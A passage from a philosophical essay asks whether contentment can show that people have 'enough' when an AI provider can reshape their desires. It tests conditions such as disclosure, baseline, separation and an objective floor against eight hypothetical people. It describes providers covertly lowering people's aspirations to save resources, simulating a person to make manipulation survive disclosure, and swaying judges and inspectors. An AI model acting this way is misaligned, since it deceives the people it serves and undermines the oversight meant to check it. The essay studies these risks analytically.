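Frankfurt's work on free will makes it difficult for him to exclude engineered contentment as unreasonable. In 1971 he argued that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A man may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. On Frankfurt's account, people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. He accepted that someone else might be responsible for a person's having a free will.

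In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), Frankfurt argued that when people identify with the motives behind their actions, how they came to do so is irrelevant. He repeated the point in a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that even if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is then responsible for what they do with it. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or another person's designs.

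If we apply this to the mayor, his contentment seems fully his own. He is content, he wants to be, and he has no conflicting desire. He therefore also meets Frankfurt's later definition of satisfaction, which is having no tendency to change how one is. Beth fits the same pattern, and Frankfurt would hold her responsible for the murder.

The two parts of Frankfurt's work are compatible, because the writings on free action are about whether people are responsible for what they do, while the essay on equality is about how much they should have. Beth can be responsible for the killing even if the psychologists owe her a great deal for what they did to her. Fischer (2010) makes a related distinction in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*. He thinks Frankfurt's idea of identification suits moral responsibility better than autonomy, because for Frankfurt people can identify with a desire without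 any rational reflection. Autonomy, in Fischer's view, also requires that people listen to their own voice.

Frankfurt could therefore hold that where people's contentment comes from affects what others owe them, even though it does not affect their responsibility. But he never gives a reason to hold this, and his argument that everyone is the product of outside causes applies to contentment as much as to action.

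His 1975 essay does contain one restriction. Frankfurt imagines a being, part devil and part neurologist, who controls a man's mind. If the controller intervenes from moment to moment, the man's inner life has no coherence of its own, and he is closer to a puppet than a person. If the controller gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone, he can be responsible for what he does. By analogy, the mayor's contentment would not be his own if a provider had to adjust his mood every morning, but it would be if the provider changed him once, and well. The awkward result is that more complete engineering is harder to object to.

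The test has a better chance if it counts people as having enough only when they are able to make the intelligent and searching appraisal that Frankfurt describes. Frankfurt did not require this, but the requirement would rule out much engineered contentment. A citizen dazed by soma cannot appraise anything. If the mayor's appraisal were searching, he might learn about the next town's council, though he would probably start by asking the provider. And if he still longed to govern, honest reflection would reveal it, without any inquiry into how his contentment arose.

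But if the provider has changed what the mayor cares about, the appraisal fails, as it does when poverty has narrowed what matters to someone. The mayor now cares more about gardening than government, and he can correctly conclude that his life suits him. Frankfurt also can't easily say that the mayor cares about the wrong things, because Frankfurt's later work argued that people cannot work out how to live without relying on what they already care about.

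If Weithman is right that Frankfurt wants people to consider their best potentialities, a searching appraisal should also notice that the mayor still has the talent for government he had before the breakfasts and no longer uses it. But people leave many of their talents unused without regret, and he would see this one the same way. Anyone who called its neglect a loss would have to say that the talent matters more than he now thinks, or that the provider had no right to change his mind about it, and Frankfurt's account of the will supports neither claim.

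## What would a manipulation-proof test need?

If an AI provider can make people content by changing them, a contentment test has to set some contentment aside and accept the rest. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several conditions that might do this, or come close to it. It is easier to see how each one works with particular people in mind:

- A retired teacher has thought carefully about her life and is content with it.
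- A village woman has never had enough food or clean water and does not expect to. The household that gives her least also taught her that women need less.
- A blind man lost his sight as an adult and came to enjoy a different kind of life.
- A minimalist spent years training herself to want few possessions.
- A saver worried about his pension until the provider showed him accurate accounts.
- The former mayor is content because the provider spent two years of breakfasts making him so.
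- A shopkeeper lives very comfortably, but a rival AI system has manipulated him into resenting what he has.
- A girl has grown up wholly in the care of AI providers, and she is happy.

Nearly everyone would agree that the village woman does not have enough and that the teacher, the blind man, the minimalist, the saver and the shopkeeper do. A good test should give at least those results. The mayor and the girl are harder cases, because both are comfortable but neither has any say in how their town is run.

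### Learning where the contentment came from

Under a disclosure condition, contentment counts only if the person would still be content after learning how it came about. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested something close to this in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes his view that people have no reason to go on accepting a moral claim once they discover that they accept it only because someone's power made them.

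Colburn gives a similar account of what is wrong with sour grapes in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*. On this account, adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which means that people are necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if it knew it thought so only because it couldn't reach them. The minimalist, by contrast, knows why she wants so little. Colburn (2015) later proposes in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go well only if the preference has no covert explanation.

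Disclosure would expose any provider whose method works only in secret. But secrecy may not be what makes a method objectionable, and *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Disclosure can also make people doubt contentment that is sound. If the teacher learned that her calm came partly from a thyroid pill, she might doubt it, though her flat and her friends would be as good as before.

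The more serious problem is that an AI provider can build contentment to survive disclosure. When someone shows the mayor the discarded drafts and the predictions of his mood, he is grateful. Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on some of them to find psychological weaknesses, then use what they learned on the rest. A provider with a good enough model of the mayor could similarly simulate the disclosure and adjust its approach until the model predicted that he would take the news well.

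### Acceptance that power has produced

Disclosure relies on the judgment of a person whom the provider may have changed. An independence condition concerns the cause of the contentment instead. The best-known version applies to states. Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust, and that a state that did this by terrorising people would become part of the problem it was meant to solve. A legitimate state therefore owes each of its subjects a justification for its power, and the power itself cannot serve as that justification.

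Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle. People's acceptance of a justification for a state's coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Aytac explains the fault as circular reasoning. People who trust their instructors only because those instructors taught them to do so have no independent reason to think the instructors deserve that trust.

Some critics think that Williams relies on moral ideals while claiming to do without them. Hall (2015) replies in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* that they have misunderstood what Williams demands of a state. That dispute matters less here, because sufficientarianism is already a moral view.

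To fit an AI provider, the principle has to drop the word "coercive", because the mayor's provider never coerced him. But if it then excludes all contentment that the provider produced, it also excludes the teacher's, which came from the pension the provider pays her. It has to exclude contentment only when the provider produced it by changing the person instead of their circumstances.

Even then, it excludes the saver, whose beliefs the provider changed by showing him accurate accounts. Aytac's explanation suggests having an accountant with no ties to the provider check the figures. The saver would then have a reason for his contentment that doesn't depend on the provider's word. The mayor's contentment is harder to check because it doesn't rest on figures.

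Williams thinks the principle is sound and the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" power. Every lasting government has schools and public holidays, and its citizens would probably feel differently about it without them. In the girl's case, the providers helped shape everything she believes and wants. If that disqualifies her contentment, it also disqualifies her discontent, and none of her feelings could count as evidence.

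Aytac raises a different problem with a case in which a ruler mistreats a group of outsiders, and the insiders come to identify with the ruler and accept the regime out of loyalty. The ruler's power has produced the insiders' acceptance, though the ruler hasn't exercised it over them. Aytac concludes that the insiders are biased, not dominated, and would discount people's acceptance of power only when it is exercised over them, directly or indirectly.

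This revision makes sense in a theory of domination, but the contentment test should not include it. An AI provider could make one town grateful by treating the next town worse. The grateful town's contentment would then be poor evidence that it had enough, even if no one had dominated it.

Aytac's version also discounts acceptance only if power is its sole cause. The mayor has his garden and his grandchildren as well as the breakfasts, so the provider could always claim to be only one cause of his contentment. A better question is whether he would be content if the breakfasts had never happened, and answering it requires a record of what he was like before they began.

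### What people wanted beforehand

Under a baseline condition, people have enough only if what they have would satisfy the aspirations they held before the provider began to influence them. Carroll and colleagues considered this remedy for AI systems in general. It removes the provider's incentive to lower what people want. The mayor's record would show that he wanted to go on governing, and the breakfasts could not change that record.

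But a baseline treats everything that happened before the provider arrived as sound. The village woman's record would show that she wanted very little. A baseline also holds people to wishes they have outgrown for good reasons. The minimalist once wanted a large house, and the blind man may have wanted to be a photographer.

People also can't ask for what they have never imagined. Nobody in 1900 could have recorded a wish for antibiotics, and a provider that found a cure for ageing could withhold it from everyone who hadn't recorded a wish for one. But people who knew the record would determine what they were owed might ask for a galaxy.

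Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more flexible check for digital minds, in which an earlier saved state of the mind could look at the effects of a later change, then approve or veto it. The saved state could learn about antibiotics and see that the blind man was thriving. Humans have no saved states, but the mayor could have given a few old friends the same power in advance, much as people appoint someone to make medical decisions for them.

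This kind of veto gives a lot of power to the past. A devout man of twenty might forbid the doubts he would have at fifty. Someone also has to wake the saved state, or call the friends together, and tell them what has happened since. If the provider does this, it can influence them too.

The girl has no baseline. Before the providers began to influence her, she wanted only milk and warmth, which they could supply for the rest of her life at almost no cost. The nearest substitute is to compare her with children whom AI systems provide for but human families raise. If those children grow up wanting a say in how their town is run and she doesn't, her upbringing probably explains the difference.

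The comparison would not show what children want before anyone shapes them, because human parents shape their children too. It would also need families outside the providers' influence, and after a few generations there might be none.

### Judgement under better conditions

Another approach asks what an idealised version of a person, better placed to judge, would think. Sumner's requirement that no further information would change someone's satisfaction is one example. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for people is what they would want for themselves if they had full information and reasoned without mistakes. This approach handles the case of the village woman well, because she would surely want clean water if she knew what dirty water was doing to her.

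Idealisation is much harder when the dispute is about values. A fully informed mayor would have to know what it would be like to live every life open to him. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no single person could take in all this. A mind that could do so might have little in common with the mayor, and it isn't obvious why its wishes should determine what he is owed.

The result may also depend on details that seem arbitrary. The mayor may reach a different conclusion depending on whether he hears first about the next town's successful council or about road deaths. *Preference purification* is the attempt to strip out such effects and find the consistent preferences underneath. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues against assuming that choices vary with context because people reason badly. The mayor might feel content in his garden and bitter outside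 the town hall, and neither feeling has to be a mistake. If there is no settled answer underneath, whoever designs the idealisation decides the result.

An insulated version of the test uses real people and improves the conditions in which they think. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes having AI systems compete on people's behalf, for example by making money or fighting wars, while the people take time to work out what they want. If the AI systems protect them well enough, the people's conclusions won't depend on who is winning the competition. A contentment test could then count only the attitudes people form under this protection.

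Christiano admits that persuasion is hard to place in this scheme. People need to talk to each other to think well, but the same conversations let them filter what they say and play on each other's fears. They could think alone for a long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, doubts that people would think well even if they were protected. Competition may have made human reasoning as good as it is, since societies often adopted better habits of inquiry to avoid conquest or catch up with richer neighbours. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like clothing fashions. Dai guesses that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value.

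Christiano is more optimistic and guesses at a loss of 10% from mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. But Christiano's main worry, that people will use AI to make a poor view permanent, applies to contentment too. Someone pleased with life might ask an AI system to keep them that way.

Insulation comes too late for the mayor. Even if everyone left him alone for a year to think, he would reason from the values the provider gave him. The girl could be insulated only from the providers who raised her, and she would still have what they taught her.

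### Being able to complain or leave

The mayor might at least have the means to act if he changed his mind. Under a live-option condition, contentment counts only if people know they can complain without punishment, change their arrangements, and leave, all without unreasonable hardship. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining and leaving "voice" and "exit" in a 1970 book about declining organisations. The condition excludes the prisoner who has trained herself to be at peace in her cell, because she couldn't leave if the peace wore off.

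Complaints also inform other people. Williams says liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting its basic obligation to justify itself. Similarly, the saver might first hear of trouble at the pension fund from a stranger's angry letter.

People who leave their provider would have to be able to take their share of resources with them, either to another provider or to a life without one. Otherwise, if AI systems own all the land and energy, people who leave would starve.

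However, these options protect only people who still have some discontent to act on. The mayor is free to complain but never wants to. An inspector could test for this kind of passivity. With the town's general agreement to such tests, the inspector might leave the streetlights off for a week without warning. If people who once wrote furious letters about late buses said nothing, their contentment with everything else would look suspicious. But the test would miss a provider that had removed only some kinds of discontent, so that the mayor might complain about the lights within the hour and still have no interest in who ran the town.

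### Goods that nobody can talk people out of

Under an objective floor, nobody has enough without certain goods or abilities, so the test doesn't depend on the mayor's state of mind. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is one such floor, and Hassoun's minimally good life is another way to set one. The village woman falls below any sensible floor, and persuasion could not change that.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest some possible minimum standards for a world of advanced AI, ordered from the one they consider best supported to the one they consider least. Everyone might have access to a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming something more than human. Each person might have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Or the humans alive at the time might control a large fraction of everything, such as 10%.

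A quadrillionth of the accessible universe would be about 400,000 stars, if there are about four billion galaxies, as Nesov estimates, and each has a hundred billion stars. If eight billion people each had that share, together they would hold 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what the 0.01% bargain would give them.

A share of this kind does not shrink when people want less, but a persuasive provider might talk them into giving it away. Christiano favours restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI would otherwise make easy. A rule that people may not sign away their basic share, at least not permanently, would be one example.

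A floor that lists abilities is harder to get right. Davies points out that the only universal human needs, such as oxygen, set the level far too low. Many philosophers therefore add autonomy, the ability to form and pursue a plan of life. But some people with severe cognitive disabilities can never have autonomy and can still have good lives, because they are happy or have loving relationships. A universal floor that includes autonomy implies that their lives can never be good enough, and that we should move them closer to autonomy even when this would do nothing for them.

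Davies concludes that autonomy can be essential for people capable of it without being essential for everyone. This seems right about people with disabilities, but it could let an AI provider lower the floor by raising the girl so that she never became capable of autonomy. To prevent this, the floor would have to depend on the abilities she could have developed with a decent upbringing. It is fairly easy to judge whether a child could have learned to read, but much harder to judge whether she could have learned to question the people who look after her.

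### Keeping the supplier away from the survey

A provider can more easily defeat all these conditions if it also controls what people know and how inspectors measure their contentment. A separation condition bars whoever supplies people from controlling either. In the cost model, a provider saves money by persuading people to want less because it also pays for their supplies, so an adviser that doesn't pay for them would save nothing.

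The adviser must not profit from discontent either, or it would have the same motive as the shopkeeper's rival. It should earn the same whatever people conclude. This is hard to arrange when the things people need someone to supply include conversation, schooling and entertainment.

People would also have to know that the adviser was honest. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with machines that enforce treaties between parties who distrust each other. The less sophisticated party could design the machine and the more sophisticated party could inspect it, which reduces the risk that either will be tricked. But this fails if the less sophisticated party can't build a good enough machine, and humans facing a far more capable provider probably couldn't.

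Bostrom and Shulman also describe a digital inspector that could examine private computers, report any crime it found and then discard its memories of everything else. A similar inspector could ask people how they felt about their lives without letting the provider learn who had complained. If its code were open, all parties could check how it worked. However, an inspector built from the same original model as the provider might share its outlook and think the mayor was doing very well, even if the two had not conspired.

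Even an honest inspector needs to be accountable to someone. Williams imagined an ideal organisation for rescuing people from cruel governments, with respected leaders, unlimited money and enough force to stand up to any state. Its one unsolved problem was who it would answer to. An adviser strong enough to resist an AI provider raises the same problem. If it answers to the people it advises, the provider may persuade them to shut it down, but if it answers to nobody, they have to trust a second powerful machine.

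### The eight people compared

The table shows the result of each test for the eight people. "Enough" means the person has enough by that test, and "Short" means they fall short. "Open" means the test gives no result, either because it sets the person's attitude aside or because the answer depends on something still in dispute.

| | Teacher | Village woman | Blind man | Minimalist | Saver | Mayor | Shopkeeper | Girl |
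|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contentment | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Short | Enough |
| What would content most people | Enough | Short | Open | Short | Enough | Open | Enough | Open |
| Reasonable contentment | Enough | Short | Enough | Enough | Enough | Open | Enough | Open |
| Disclosure | Enough | Open | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Short | Enough |
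| Independence | Enough | Open | Enough | Enough | Open | Open | Short | Open |
| Baseline | Enough | Enough | Short | Short | Enough | Short | Enough | Open |
| Better judgement | Enough | Short | Enough | Enough | Enough | Open | Open | Open |
| Live option | Enough | Open | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Short | Open |
| Objective floor | Enough | Short | Enough | Enough | Enough | Open | Enough | Open |
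| Separation | Enough | Short | Enough | Enough | Enough | Short | Short | Open |

The disclosure row assumes that both manipulators were skilful enough for the mayor to stay content and the shopkeeper to stay resentful after learning the truth. The separation row assumes separation from the start, so the breakfasts never happened and an outsider told the village woman about clean water. Separation doesn't help the shopkeeper, because the system that manipulated him wasn't his supplier.

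Only reasonable contentment and the objective floor give the expected verdict on all six of the easier cases, and their rows are identical. This supports the suspicion that "reasonable" is just another name for an objective floor, though the two could still differ over the composer who needs a piano. Neither settles the mayor's case or the girl's, because people disagree about whether it is reasonable to be content without a say in public life, and whether such a say belongs on the objective floor's list.

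Huseby's version sets the threshold at what would content most people, so a provider can lower it for everybody by persuading only some of them. The table doesn't show this weakness. Suppose a hundred people need different amounts to be content, from one unit for the first person to a hundred for the last. If "most" means at least 51 people, the threshold is 51 units. If the provider persuades only the eleven people who need between 41 and 51 units to be content with 40, then 51 people are content at 40 units, and the threshold falls to 40 for everybody. The other 89 want what they wanted before, but the 49 of them who need more than 40 units now have a weaker claim because the provider persuaded other people.

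### When the judges have been influenced too

Most of the conditions require a judgement from someone other than the contented person, such as whether the mayor's reflection was honest, what the girl could have become, or what belongs on the list. These judges need to know what is possible. The village woman's contentment looks unreasonable because clean water exists and people could bring it to her. If nobody knew how to clean water, her health would suffer just as much, but it would be much less clear that anyone owed her better.

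In a world that AI systems run, the provider may be the best source on what is possible, such as how many more years of life its medicine could add or whether a human town council could still do a decent job. Judges who refuse to listen to it will lack this information, but listening will expose them to a persuader that already outperforms expert debaters.

Adding more judges may not help. A larger panel corrects for judges' separate mistakes, but it makes things worse when the provider has persuaded them all toward the same wrong verdict. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong about 8% of the time on a panel of eleven, and almost never on a panel of 101. But if the provider talks to all the judges and raises each one's chance of being wrong to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time on a panel of eleven and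 about 98% of the time on a panel of 101.

The judges could rely on AI advisers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that humans would find it hard to verify that an AI system was honest, especially one capable of strategic thinking, and harder still to convince the wider public. They suggest a chain of trust in which different people trust different experts, and each expert checks a different AI system. If the systems agree, people who know nothing about AI have some reason to believe them. This is useful only if the systems are independent of one another.

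Judges can also ask for demonstrations, which depend less on trust. If the provider says it can't extend people's lives, the judges can't easily check. But if a rival says it can, the judges can ask the rival to treat some mice. A demonstration can prove that something is possible, but not that the provider has mentioned everything it could do. Rivals are therefore useful even though they gain from discontent, because they have a strong incentive to reveal what the provider has left out.

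An objective floor reduces the problem because people can set it early. A provider that becomes very persuasive in twenty years can't influence a decision made today. It could try to influence later revisions, so the rules could make the floor easy to raise and very hard to lower. A floor that gives people a fixed fraction of all resources needs less revision, because it rises as the economy grows.

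If the floor were the whole test, though, contentment would no longer count. A provider that supplied everything on the list would owe nothing more to the composer without a piano, or to a town whose people had every listed good but were miserable for an unforeseen reason.

### Discontent as a veto

Contentment could keep a smaller role as a one-sided test, in which discontent counts against the provider but contentment doesn't prove that it has given people enough. Davies's threshold of tolerability already works somewhat like this, because people who tolerate bad conditions keep their other claims.

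A provider that would rather supply less has a motive to remove discontent and none to create it. If people are discontented despite everything the provider has told them, it probably didn't cause their discontent. Courts give extra weight to an admission that harms the person who makes it for much the same reason. Contentment is much weaker evidence than discontent, because the provider would want people to be content whether or not they had enough.

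The argument depends on who has been talking to people. The shopkeeper's discontent is what the provider's rival wanted, so it deserves no more weight than the mayor's contentment. The rich man is also discontented, because he still wants his yacht. Williams makes a similar point about demands on the state. People may make no demand because those in power have trained them to accept their situation, and anyone who feels aggrieved can make one. So whether people make a demand doesn't show whether the state has something to justify.

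Discontent should therefore start an inquiry without deciding its result. The provider would have to show that it had met the floor and that the remaining complaint was unreasonable, or that nothing it could supply would help. The composer would probably get her piano, and the rich man would probably not get his yacht. In the shopkeeper's case, the inquiry might reveal what the rival had been telling him. Discontented people could also win goods that nobody had thought to list, which a floor alone would not give them.

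Even so, a veto does not remove the incentive to manipulate. If complaints are expensive for the provider, it still gains by making people less likely to complain. The cost model shows how much a floor on supply helps. Without one, the provider supplied only 50 of the 100 units the person first wanted. If it must supply at least 80 units whatever the person wants, lowering aspirations below 80 saves it nothing, so it lowers them by only 20, which costs 4, and spends 84 in all. The floor matters more if persuasion is ten times cheaper, because the provider then supplies 80 units instead of none.

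A floor of 100 would remove any incentive to manipulate people who aspire to 100 or less. If someone wants more than that, the provider could still save resources by persuading them to want less. Separation could reduce the remaining incentive by keeping the provider away from at least some of the people whose complaints can start an inquiry. A few thousand people who received the same goods as everyone else, but got their news, schooling and company elsewhere, might notice a loss that the mayor no longer minds.

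They might also speak for the girl, who will never start an inquiry herself. If they said they could not be content without a say in how their town was run, the provider would have to explain why she should be content without one.
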